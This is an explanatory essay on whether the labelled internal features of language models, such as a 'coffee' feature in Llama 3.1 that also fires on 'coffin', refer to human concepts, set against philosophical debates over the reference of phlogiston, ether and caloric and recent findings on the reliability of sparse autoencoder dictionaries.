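# Judging whether a model's internal features refer to the same things as human concepts

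## What a feature is, and what it means to ask what it refers to

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Much of the work consists of finding internal quantities that vary with the input and naming them in ordinary words, such as "deception" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Whether such a name is right depends partly on measurement and partly on what it takes for one thing to be about another, a question philosophers debated long before neural networks existed.

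Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, has an internal quantity labelled "references to coffee". In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ran sample text through the model and found that the quantity rises on "coffee shop", as the label suggests, but also on "coffin". They then suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. Without the suppression, the model wrote about a coffin. With it, the model still described a burial but avoided "coffin" and used related words like "casket", which don't contain the letters "coff".

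Ronge and colleagues suspect that this quantity refers to a string of characters, not to coffee. But they also point out that such a mismatch could arise because the quantity combines several human concepts, because the description is bad, or because the attempt to control the model through the quantity failed. Another quantity in the same model, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", matches the concept much better. It responds to "espresso" and to discussion of coffee in German and Japanese. When the researchers increased it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, its previous answer. However, it doesn't respond to "ristretto" or "crema".

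### How researchers find features and label them

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network revises in turn. These numbers are the model's activations, and a neuron is a single unit that produces one of them. Searching for meaning in individual neurons is difficult because some respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron, in a small language model, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

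So researchers also look at directions. A direction is a set of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying the activations h₁, h₂, h₃… by their weights w₁, w₂, w₃… and adding the results gives a single number, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …, which measures how far the model's state points in that direction. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction.

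One of the two common ways to find a direction worth naming is to choose a concept first and then train a probe for it. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on activations to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is true.

With a sparse autoencoder it is the other way round. This is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, an activation vector x becomes

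x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f(x) is the strength of that entry on the input at hand, and b is a constant. Training rewards the second network for reconstructing x accurately and penalises it for using large strengths, so that on any one input most of the strengths are zero. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and, from 8 billion samples of its activity, learned dictionaries ranging from 512 entries to 131,072. The coffee entries in Llama 3.1 come from dictionaries of the same type, with more than 30,000 entries for each of the model's 32 layers.

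A feature is a measurable internal quantity (a neuron, a direction or a dictionary entry) that someone has proposed as a unit of representation. A label is the human description a researcher attaches to it.

Dictionary entries have no labels, and there are far too many to study by hand. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes how early interpretability researchers looked through the data that activated each feature and wrote descriptions themselves, while later ones prompted a language model to do it. The usual procedure is to collect passages on which the feature activates and ask a language model to summarise what they have in common. The language model then predicts, from the summary alone, how strongly the feature will activate on new passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

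This could turn "coff" into "coffee" because ordinary text presumably mentions coffee far more often than coffins, so a summary of typical examples would be right nearly all the time. The procedure also covers only what activates the feature, not what the feature does afterwards. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a paper on what causal evidence interpretability claims need, that a good score shows that the description predicts activation on new text but doesn't confirm the feature's causal role. They add that such scores can be high even for random structure.

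Features' labels can also differ in ways that their responses don't. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee features from one layer of Llama 3.1, with labels ranging from "references to cafés and coffee culture" to "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", and wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label. On three of the five lists, another feature responded more strongly than the one the list was written for. Conversely, three features in different layers share the exact label "references to coffee" but respond differently to the same passage about coffee.

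### Reference, extension and co-reference

Reference is the relation between a word, concept or other representation and the thing, kind or property it is about. The name "Barack Obama" refers to a particular man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) focuses on words but counts concepts, mental maps and pictures among the things that can refer. There is no obvious reason to rule out in advance that a direction in a network's activations can refer too.

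The extension of a concept is the set of all cases to which it correctly applies. The extension of "rabbit", to use an example from Putnam (1975), *The meaning of 'meaning'*, is the set of rabbits. Putnam warns that this is a severe idealisation, since most words have borderline cases, and the line between clear and borderline cases is itself fuzzy. He also shows that extension isn't the whole of meaning. If every creature with a heart has a kidney, and every creature with a kidney has a heart, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but express different concepts.

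Two representations co-refer when they are about the same thing, even if they differ in other ways. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, but people used the first for an evening star and the second for a morning star before discovering that they were the same object. Someone who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same man can believe that Cicero was a Roman and that Tully wasn't.

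Two people can therefore talk about the same thing while believing different things about it. An English speaker in 1750 did not know that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, but on Putnam's account the word "water" had the same extension then as in 1950. He imagines a liquid on a distant planet that looks and tastes exactly like water but has a quite different chemical make-up. The speaker of 1750 would have called it water and been mistaken, even though no one alive could have pointed out the mistake. Two words can also refer to different things when the speaker has the same concept for both. Putnam says that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" refers to elms and his word "beech" to beeches.

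A feature's extension is the set of things it correctly applies to, so a record of the inputs that activate it doesn't settle its extension, just as a record of everything a person in 1750 called water wouldn't settle what "water" meant. Calling a feature's label right means claiming that the feature and the human concept co-refer. That claim can be true even if some activations are mistakes, since "water" still refers to water when people misidentify a few liquids. The claim can also be false when all the observed activations fit the label. For example, in a collection of text without the word "coffin", a feature for coffee and a feature for the letters "coff" could be very hard to tell apart.

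Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, holds that part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Ronge and colleagues adopt these conditions as a working hypothesis. Both are sensible, but the activation condition, read literally, doesn't require the part to stay inactive on everything else. A feature that activates on every mention of coffee and every mention of coffins would satisfy that condition for the concept of coffee.

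### One word for two things

Interpretability writing uses "feature" both for something inside the model and for a property of the world, which obscures the question of what a feature refers to. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two well-known papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly treat features as parts of the network, connected by weights, but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features belong to the dog. In Elhage and colleagues (2022), features are mostly things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes they are directions in the network.

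*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends using the distinction philosophers of mind draw between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, like the lines on a map. The content is what it represents, like the territory the map shows. What a model represents and how it represents it are then separate research questions that may need different methods.

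The slip can answer the question before anyone has investigated it. If "the coffee feature" means a property of the input, namely being about coffee, then it has to do with coffee by definition, but if it means entry 30,028 in the dictionary for layer 29, someone has to show that it does. Even careful definitions can build in the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts the concept's presence and is causally relevant to it. Under that definition, an internal quantity wrongly labeled "coffee" doesn't count as a feature of coffee, even a misnamed one. Joshi and colleagues use "feature" for any subspace of the model's representations, and treat whether a given one means anything as a separate empirical question. Their broader definition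 is better for asking about reference because it lets a researcher point to a feature without first deciding what it is about.

### Who is the theorist?

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether the central terms of discarded theories, such as "phlogiston" and "ether", referred to anything. We can apply that dispute to features in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

One comparison treats the model as the theorist. It has learned from data to predict what comes next, and has developed internal representations that help it do so. A researcher who asks what those representations are about is like a modern chemist reading an eighteenth-century notebook. Some machine-learning researchers already use this comparison. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) holds that the internal representations of large models grow more alike because the models are approaching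 the structure of one underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) notes that Huh and colleagues connect this to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories progressively reveal the structure of the world. Landau and Keren are not persuaded, because the evidence only compares which inputs the models treat as alike. They argue that two models could agree on all of these similarities and it would still be open what any internal state of either one represents.

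It is harder to judge what a model's feature refers to than what the old chemists' terms referred to, because the chemists wrote down what they took their substances to be. A dictionary entry has only a label that somebody else gave it.

In the other comparison, the researcher is the theorist, and the suspect term is the researcher's own, such as "the deception feature". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe features as unseen entities that researchers "must posit and discover like subatomic particles in physics". Such a posit can fail, because there may be no single thing in the model for "the deception feature" to name, or there may be several. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests may be only one of many structures involved in refusal. The human word may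 also be the problem. Williams and colleagues report the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, and it is highly controversial whether current models have intentions.

The two comparisons concern different relations. If we treat the model as the theorist, the term is the feature, and its referent, if it has one, is something outside the feature, such as coffee, a spelling or a lie. If we treat the researcher as the theorist, the term is a phrase in a paper, and its referent would be something inside the model. The answers can differ for a single case. The phrase "the coffee feature in layer 29" refers to something real if it simply means entry 30,028, but that entry may be about letters rather than coffee.

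### The possible verdicts

Comparing a feature with the human concept in its label can have four outcomes. The Llama features that Ronge and colleagues examined include a plausible candidate for each outcome, though none is a settled case.

- **Same referent.** The feature is about what the human concept is about. The well-behaved coffee feature, which works across languages and moves the model's output towards coffee, is a fair candidate.
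- **Same referent, misrepresented.** The feature is about that thing but sometimes applies to something else in error. This would be true of the feature that activates on coffins if it were really about coffee.
- **A different but accurate division of the world.** The feature is about something else and gets that right. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" ignores the word "coffee" on its own and responds mainly to what follows "cup of" or "drank", poison included. It may be tracking whatever somebody drinks.
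- **No referent.** Nothing answers to the term. A feature labelled as mentions of climate change is active on more than 96% of all tokens, and it is doubtful that it picks out anything in the text. Where the researcher is the theorist, the same verdict means that the model contains nothing for the researcher's phrase to name.

Misrepresentation and a different division are the hardest of these to tell apart, because the same activations fit both. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this difficulty the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren describe it with an example in his style. A state in an animal's brain occurs when the animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it could mean "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Counting how often dogs and horses produce the state won't settle which it means. The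 funeral sentence is some evidence about the coffee case, since suppressing a feature about coffins themselves should have made "casket" less likely too. But it is only one sentence, and the reasoning assumes that a feature's effects help determine what it is about.

That assumption belongs to one of three criteria for deciding what a representation refers to. Under the causal criterion, it refers to whatever caused it to be introduced, learned or activated. Under the descriptive criterion, it refers to whatever fits the description attached to it. Under the functional criterion, it refers to whatever its use in the system depends on. These criteria may well give different answers for the feature that activates on coffins. The text that shaped the feature was presumably mostly about coffee, its label fits only coffee, and in the one test at the graveside, it controlled a spelling in the model's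 output.

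## What phlogiston, ether and caloric were, and why their reference is disputed

Terms from discarded theories are good test cases for these criteria because later science describes what was actually there. Phlogiston, the ether and caloric are among the most discussed. Scientists believed each was a real but invisible substance and used the idea to make correct predictions, but modern chemistry and physics include no such substances.

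### Phlogiston

Georg Ernst Stahl, a German physician and chemist, gave the phlogiston theory its classic form in the early eighteenth century. He held that everything that burns contains phlogiston, a substance that makes it flammable, and that burning releases the phlogiston. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so chemists thought it especially rich in phlogiston.

Stahl applied the same idea to metals. Many metals, when heated in air, turn into a dull powder that eighteenth-century chemists called a calx and modern chemists call an oxide. Stahl treated this change, calcination, as a kind of burning in which the metal loses its phlogiston. A metal was therefore a compound, and its calx was one of the ingredients. Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist whose theory replaced Stahl's, had it the other way round:

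Stahl: metal → calx + phlogiston

Lavoisier: metal + oxygen → calx

Heating a calx with charcoal turns it back into metal, which is how smelters get metal from many ores. On Stahl's theory, phlogiston passes from the charcoal into the calx. His demonstration used molten tin, which forms an ash on its surface. Stirring in a little oil, pitch or tallow, all of which burn, turns the ash back into tin.

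Chemists also held that animals breathe out phlogiston and that air can absorb only a limited amount of it. According to the notes in Le Moyne College's *Oxygen, an Element in Air*, an annotated extract from the English chemist Joseph Priestley, they thought a fire in a closed space goes out because the air has become saturated with phlogiston. Priestley found that plants make stale air breathable again. He concluded that they take back the phlogiston that breathing gives off, as *Gases, God and the balance of nature* (McEvoy, 2015) describes. Chemists could thus explain a candle flame, a metal turning to powder, an animal's breathing and a smelting furnace in the same way. Modern chemistry still groups these processes together, as oxidation and reduction.

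The theory also led to a prediction that a list of known facts about burning would not have suggested. In 1766 Henry Cavendish collected "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, by dissolving metals in acid, and suggested that it was phlogiston escaping from the metals. If so, a calx heated in inflammable air should turn back into metal without any charcoal. In the early 1780s Priestley focused sunlight on lead calx in a vessel of the gas, and the gas disappeared and lead appeared. On the modern account, the hydrogen had taken oxygen from the calx and formed water. The experiment works with only some calxes.

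Weight was harder to explain, because a calx weighs more than the metal it came from, although on Stahl's theory the metal has lost something. According to Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, only a few of the theory's defenders entertained the idea that phlogiston has negative weight, though popular accounts give this as their reply. Others more sensibly accepted Lavoisier's evidence that the metal absorbs something from the air, and added that it also loses phlogiston. Richard Kirwan thought the calx might have absorbed "fixed air", or carbon dioxide. But chemists could extract no carbon dioxide from calxes free of carbon impurities, and Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791.

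In 1784 Cavendish proposed a better version of the phlogiston theory, in which absorbing oxygen amounts to losing phlogiston and gaining water, which accounts for the extra weight. He wrote that phlogiston "explains all phenomena, at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory. Chang finds no contradiction in this position and thinks it is hard to say which of the two theories fitted the evidence worse.

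By then chemists no longer agreed on what phlogiston was. Stahl thought it was an ingredient that nobody could isolate, while Cavendish in 1766 took it to be a gas that could be collected in a jar. Priestley, according to McEvoy, came to rank several gases by how much phlogiston they contained. Whether something fits the description of phlogiston therefore depends on which description is used.

### Priestley's new air

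In 1774 Priestley acquired a burning lens twelve inches across and began heating various substances to see what gases they gave off. On 1 August he tried *mercurius calcinatus*, the red calx of mercury. He put it in a vessel full of liquid mercury, which stood upside down in a basin of mercury, and focused sunlight on the calx. This produced three or four times the powder's volume of gas. The gas did not dissolve in water, and a candle burned in it with "a remarkably vigorous flame".

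Priestley took seven months to decide what the new gas was. At first he thought it was similar to a gas he already knew, now called nitrous oxide, in which candles can burn brightly but animals can't live. He also suspected that the apothecary had sold him the wrong powder, so he obtained other samples, including one in Paris, where he told Lavoisier about the gas. On 1 March 1775 he tried his standard test for the goodness of air, which was to mix the air with "nitrous air" (nitric oxide) over water. If the air is breathable, the mixture turns red and shrinks, because nitric oxide and oxygen form a red gas that dissolves in the water. The new gas passed, and Priestley concluded that it was ordinary air. The next day a candle still burned in the leftover mixture, which could not have happened if the gas were ordinary air, but he kept telling friends that it was.

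Priestley changed his mind about the new gas after testing it on a mouse. He expected a mouse to live for a quarter of an hour in two ounce-measures of common air, but it lasted half an hour in the same amount of the new gas and revived when he held it to the fire. He knew that one mouse proved little, so he went back to the nitrous air test and kept adding nitrous air until the mixture stopped shrinking. From the amount he had added, he judged the gas to be between four and five times as good as common air.

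His explanation relied on the phlogiston theory. He believed that air takes phlogiston from nitrous air in this test. The new gas could take more than common air could, so it must have contained less to begin with. He called it dephlogisticated air. It was in fact oxygen, which mercury calx gives off when hot, leaving the metal behind:

2HgO → 2Hg + O₂

This reaction was awkward for Stahl's theory, since the calx became a metal again with no charcoal to supply phlogiston.

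Priestley collected a real gas, which mice breathed, and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without its phlogiston. But phlogiston does not exist, so air cannot lose it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that the name referred to oxygen in some uses and not in others.

### The ether

Water waves are movements of water, and sound is a movement of air. Physicists who thought that light was a wave assumed that it must also be a movement of something, and that this substance filled the space between the sun and the earth. They called it the ether. The idea was much older. Votsis's *Taking up Space* traces it from Aristotle, who thought the heavens were made of ether, through Descartes, who thought swirling particles filled all of space, to Newton, who suggested that differences in the ether's density might cause gravity.

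In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel proposed an ether whose only role was to carry light. He thought it vibrated at right angles to the light's direction of travel. This explained polarisation, because such a vibration can be up and down or side to side, and a material can let one through and block the other. Siméon Denis Poisson, who doubted the theory, calculated that on Fresnel's assumptions the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, because waves from all around the edge arrive there in step. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

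Fresnel also found equations for how much light a surface reflects at different angles. Physicists kept these equations even after completely changing their view of what was vibrating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains that the same equations follow from James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, in which light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields. Maxwell still believed in the ether and tried to model it with vortices.

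The ether's mechanical properties were hard to explain. In ordinary matter, vibrations of Fresnel's kind travel through the bulk of a stiff solid but not through a fluid, yet planets would have to move through the ether without slowing down. To explain certain observations of starlight, Fresnel also had to suppose that moving bodies drag some of the ether with them. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect that the earth's motion through the ether should have on the speed of light, and did not find it. In 1905 Einstein's special theory of relativity explained the observations without a medium to serve as a standard of rest.

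Votsis considers the ether a useful placeholder, a name for the unknown cause of a set of phenomena, to which physicists added details they could test. The word might have a referent if it meant only "whatever carries light", but a referent is much harder to find if the ether's stiffness and state of rest were part of the meaning.

### Caloric

Lavoisier got rid of phlogiston but proposed an invisible fluid, caloric, as the matter of heat. Its particles were supposed to repel one another, so a body that absorbed caloric expanded, and enough of it melted a solid or turned a liquid to gas. Lavoisier put caloric near the top of his 1789 table of elements, next to light.

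Lavoisier also needed caloric to explain fire. He thought oxygen gas was an oxygen base combined with a great deal of caloric. In burning, the base joined the fuel and the caloric came out as heat. Chang complains that modern admirers of Lavoisier tend to leave this out, along with the objections his contemporaries raised. They pointed out that gunpowder burns without air, using oxygen already in a solid, and that burning charcoal gives off plenty of heat even though it produces a gas, which should have kept its caloric.

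The best-known success of the caloric theory concerned the speed of sound. Newton had calculated that sound should travel through air at a speed of

v = √(P/ρ)

where P is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. At the freezing point of water, this gives about 280 metres per second. The true figure is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace found the missing part. A sound wave squeezes the air so quickly that heat has no time to escape. Laplace thought that squeezing air brings out caloric that had been hidden in it, which warms the air and makes it push back harder, so that the wave travels faster. His corrected formula was

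v = √(γP/ρ)

where γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air γ is about 1.4, and the formula gives 331 metres per second.

Physicists still use Laplace's formula, but they now explain the warming of the air differently, saying that compressing a gas does work on it and so raises the energy of its molecules. Caloric was supposed to be a fluid that nobody could create or destroy, so it could not explain why friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat, and physicists gave up caloric over the following years.

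### Would success be a miracle?

Scientific realists hold that our successful theories are at least roughly true and that their central terms refer to real things. Hilary Putnam, who also devised the example of the waterlike liquid on another planet, gave the best-known reason in 1975: realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If there were no electrons, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that calculations about electrons keep giving the right answers. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, sets out this no-miracles argument in steps:

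1. If scientific theories are approximately true, they will typically succeed.
2. If their central terms refer, they will generally succeed.
3. Scientific theories do succeed.
4. So, probably, they are approximately true and their terms refer.

The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, because theories might succeed for other reasons, but realists argue that truth and reference best explain their success. Interpretability researchers reason similarly when they accept the label "coffee" for a feature because the label predicts when the feature activates, or because increasing the feature makes a model talk about coffee.

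Realists can't require a theory to be right about everything for its terms to refer, because then hardly any old terms would. Putnam required only that something approximately fit the theory's description. John Dalton was wrong about much of how atoms behave, but by this standard his word "atom" referred to atoms. Putnam thought that "phlogiston" and "ether" did not meet even this standard.

### Laudan's reply

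Laudan argued against Putnam using Putnam's own verdict that "ether" does not refer. The ether theories of the nineteenth century were among the most successful of their time. Laudan writes of the bright spot in the disc's shadow, "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" Atomic theory was doing much worse, although its central term did refer. Success and reference can therefore each occur without the other. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents also referred to something real, the moving masses beneath the continents, but had little success for some thirty years.

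Laudan lists a dozen theories that he considers successful but whose central terms, by present standards, did not refer to anything. The list includes phlogiston, caloric, the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine and two kinds of ether. He guesses that for every successful theory whose terms did refer, there are half a dozen whose terms didn't.

A realist might set aside most of the list as immature science. That is reasonable for the humours but not for the ether, since Putnam himself counted physics as mature if any science is. Realists might also claim only that *some* of a successful theory's terms refer. Laudan thinks this gives up too much, because realists want a theory's success to be evidence for its deepest and least observable parts. If tests support only some parts, an invisible substance like the ether may not be among them.

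Kitcher and the philosopher Stathis Psillos accept that consequence and try to identify which parts of a theory produced its success. Psillos argues, for example, that the successes of the caloric theory did not depend on heat being a substance. Kyle Stanford objects that this is too easy with hindsight, because realists use modern physics to decide which parts of the old theory were true and then credit those same parts with its success. Psillos replies that scientists can often identify the source of a theory's success before they have a replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein already accepted that Newton's law of attraction explained most of the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, and he needed a new theory only for the remainder.

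### A long record of failure, or a few counterexamples

Philosophers have drawn two arguments from Laudan's paper. One, called the pessimistic induction, is that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's successful theories are probably false too.

The pessimistic induction needs a fair sample of theories, and Laudan's list isn't one, because he chose the cases himself and they all date from before the twentieth century. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories from various sources and picked 40 at random. He classed 72% as accepted and only 15% as abandoned. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a pessimist expects many of the accepted theories to be abandoned too.

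Even a fair sample of theories could mislead. Suppose that only 20 out of 1,000 theories are true, that all 20 succeed, and that 5% of the false ones succeed by luck. Then 49 false theories succeed, more than twice the number of successful true ones. A historian who saw this record might conclude that success is unrelated to truth, although true theories are twenty times as likely to succeed as false ones. Peter Lewis raised this objection in 2001. It supports treating success as evidence of truth, but it doesn't help the realist much, because a successful theory in this example is still more likely to be false than true.

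The other argument requires only a few good counterexamples. The no-miracles argument assumes that only truth and reference can decently explain a theory's success. If Fresnel and Laplace made precise, surprising and correct predictions with theories about substances that don't exist, there must be some other explanation, at least in those cases, and it might cover modern theories too. The conclusion is also more modest, since it is only that the success of today's theories is a weaker reason to believe them than realists thought, not that those theories are false.

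This second argument seems stronger, since it doesn't depend on how anyone counts theories. It isn't decisive, because realists say only that success makes reference probable, so they can tolerate some exceptions. But each case still matters, because if "ether" did refer to something, realists have one less exception to explain. C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg defended realism this way, suggesting that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field.

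Whether that works depends on the criterion for reference. Under the causal criterion, almost every old term refers to something, because the phenomena that led scientists to introduce it usually have causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious problem for the causal theory. Under a strict descriptive criterion, almost no old term refers, because the referent would have to fit everything scientists believed about the substance. The table lists the main modern candidates for what each of the four terms refers to.

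| Term | Modern candidate | What makes it tempting |
|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | Hydrogen | It burns, metals release it from acids, and it turns some calxes back into metal. Cavendish and others identified it with phlogiston. |
| | Electrons | A metal gives them up when it becomes a calx and gets them back when it becomes a metal again. |
| | Chemical energy | Fuel and air together release it in burning, and charcoal is a good source of it. |
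| | Nothing | No single substance leaves everything that burns. |
| Dephlogisticated air | Oxygen | Priestley collected it, tested it and gave it to mice to breathe. |
| | Nothing | The name describes air without its phlogiston, and phlogiston may not exist. |
| Ether | The electromagnetic field | Light is a wave in it, and Fresnel's equations for reflection hold for it. |
| | Spacetime | It is everywhere, and in Einstein's later theory of gravity it has physical properties of its own. |
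| | Nothing | No material medium with a state of rest carries light. |
| Caloric | Thermal energy | Adding it usually makes a body hotter, and it passes from hot bodies to cold ones. |
| | Entropy | It enters a body along with heat, and in an ideal reversible process its total amount stays the same, as that of caloric was meant to. |
| | Nothing | Heat is not a substance, and friction can go on producing it. |

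## Whether a labelled feature is a real part of the model

A phrase like "the coffee feature" might name nothing, as each of the old terms might have. Entry 30,028 in the dictionary for layer 29 exists as a list of numbers in a file, but a sparse autoencoder produced that list, and the model may not use that direction as a unit. Similarly, a surveyor can give every tree in a forest a map square although the forest contains no squares. If dictionary entries are like map squares, their boundaries come from the method that found them, and it is too early to ask what they refer to.

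### Labels that fit random networks

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary for any activations it receives, so researchers can test it on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They made dictionaries for the trained models, for copies with random parameters, and for the models before training. A language model then labelled 100 entries from each dictionary and used the labels to judge which tokens had activated each entry.

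In many settings the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so two occurrences of "coffee" had different vectors. In this control, the labels did little better than guessing. So the labels in the random networks reflected something in the text rather than anything the networks had learned.

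A little algebra shows how this could happen. Suppose that the vector x entering a network is a sum of a few directions out of many possible ones:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where most of the strengths z are zero. Multiplying x by a matrix of random weights W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + z₃(Wd₃) + …

The directions have changed, but the same few strengths are non-zero, and a sparse autoencoder can still look for them. Real networks apply non-linear steps as well as matrix multiplications, but in small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with non-linear steps also preserve this kind of structure and may add to it.

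The dictionaries did differ in the later layers, where entries from trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those from random models stayed tied to one or a few. This makes the Llama feature that responds to "espresso" and to discussion of coffee in Japanese a better candidate for a real part of the model than the one that responds to "coff".

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model alone and randomised parts of the dictionary. In one version they fixed every entry's direction at random. In another they fixed the weights that decide which inputs activate each entry. In a third, each direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.) The partly random dictionaries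 scored nearly as well as the fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to what the model does | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version still allows each direction a large learned component. A direction with cosine similarity 0.8 to a random vector r can be 0.8r + 0.6v, where training can set v to any direction at right angles to r. The scores therefore show that a dictionary can pass the usual tests with much less freedom to find the right directions than researchers thought it needed, but they don't prove that trained directions are arbitrary.

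Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 directions they chose, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in this data. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. They matched the entries of two dictionaries in pairs, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, both for their directions and for the weights that activate them. By this measure, two dictionaries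 of about 32,000 entries for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their entries, and two of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, each trained with a different seed, about 35% of a dictionary's entries still appeared in none of the other eight.

Some unshared entries had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. However, dictionaries overlap more when they are smaller or come from an older type of sparse autoencoder.

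Entries that fail to reappear also tend to differ from those that do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On average, an entry reappeared in about three quarters of the other dictionaries, but few entries were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. Labels mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable entries and 11.3% of stable ones, so a feature for the letters "coff" would be of the less reliable type. Removing unstable entries damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries to make up for their being active less often.

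Yet the unstable entries from one seed together covered much the same region of activation space as those from another, so they weren't noise. Similarly, two people can locate every point on a floor, one by measuring along the walls and the other along the diagonals, but neither set of lines is part of the floor. A stable entry is a fair candidate for a unit of the model, but for an unstable one, the better candidate is the region it shares with its neighbours. A label on a single unstable entry may therefore describe one way of dividing up that region rather than a part of the model.

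### A test for atomic features

If a model does have basic features, different dictionaries ought to agree on some of them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out which ones. They assume that a model's representation of a text x is exactly

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

with M directions in all, of which at most K are active on any one text. Provided that the texts cover enough combinations of features, they prove that no other dictionary can reproduce f exactly with fewer than K active entries per text. A dictionary with fewer than M entries in total must, on some texts, use at least 2K of them. One with the same M and K is the original in a different order. In this sense the features are atomic.

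They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word at first, but to describe a tree on its own, the person needs both "sidewalktree" and a second invented word, "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, and they reproduce activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, a small dictionary still finds the atoms that are most prevalent in its training text, and that larger ones add rarer atoms. They tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search:

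- Features in a small dictionary should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should share the features that are common in both. Pairs of dictionaries shared 26–59% of their features, while a standard statistical method for finding directions managed at most 15%.
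- A broad feature that breaks up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows should return when the dictionary is larger still. In hierarchies of places, species and word prefixes, the two largest sizes recovered every level best, and some broad features did vanish and come back.

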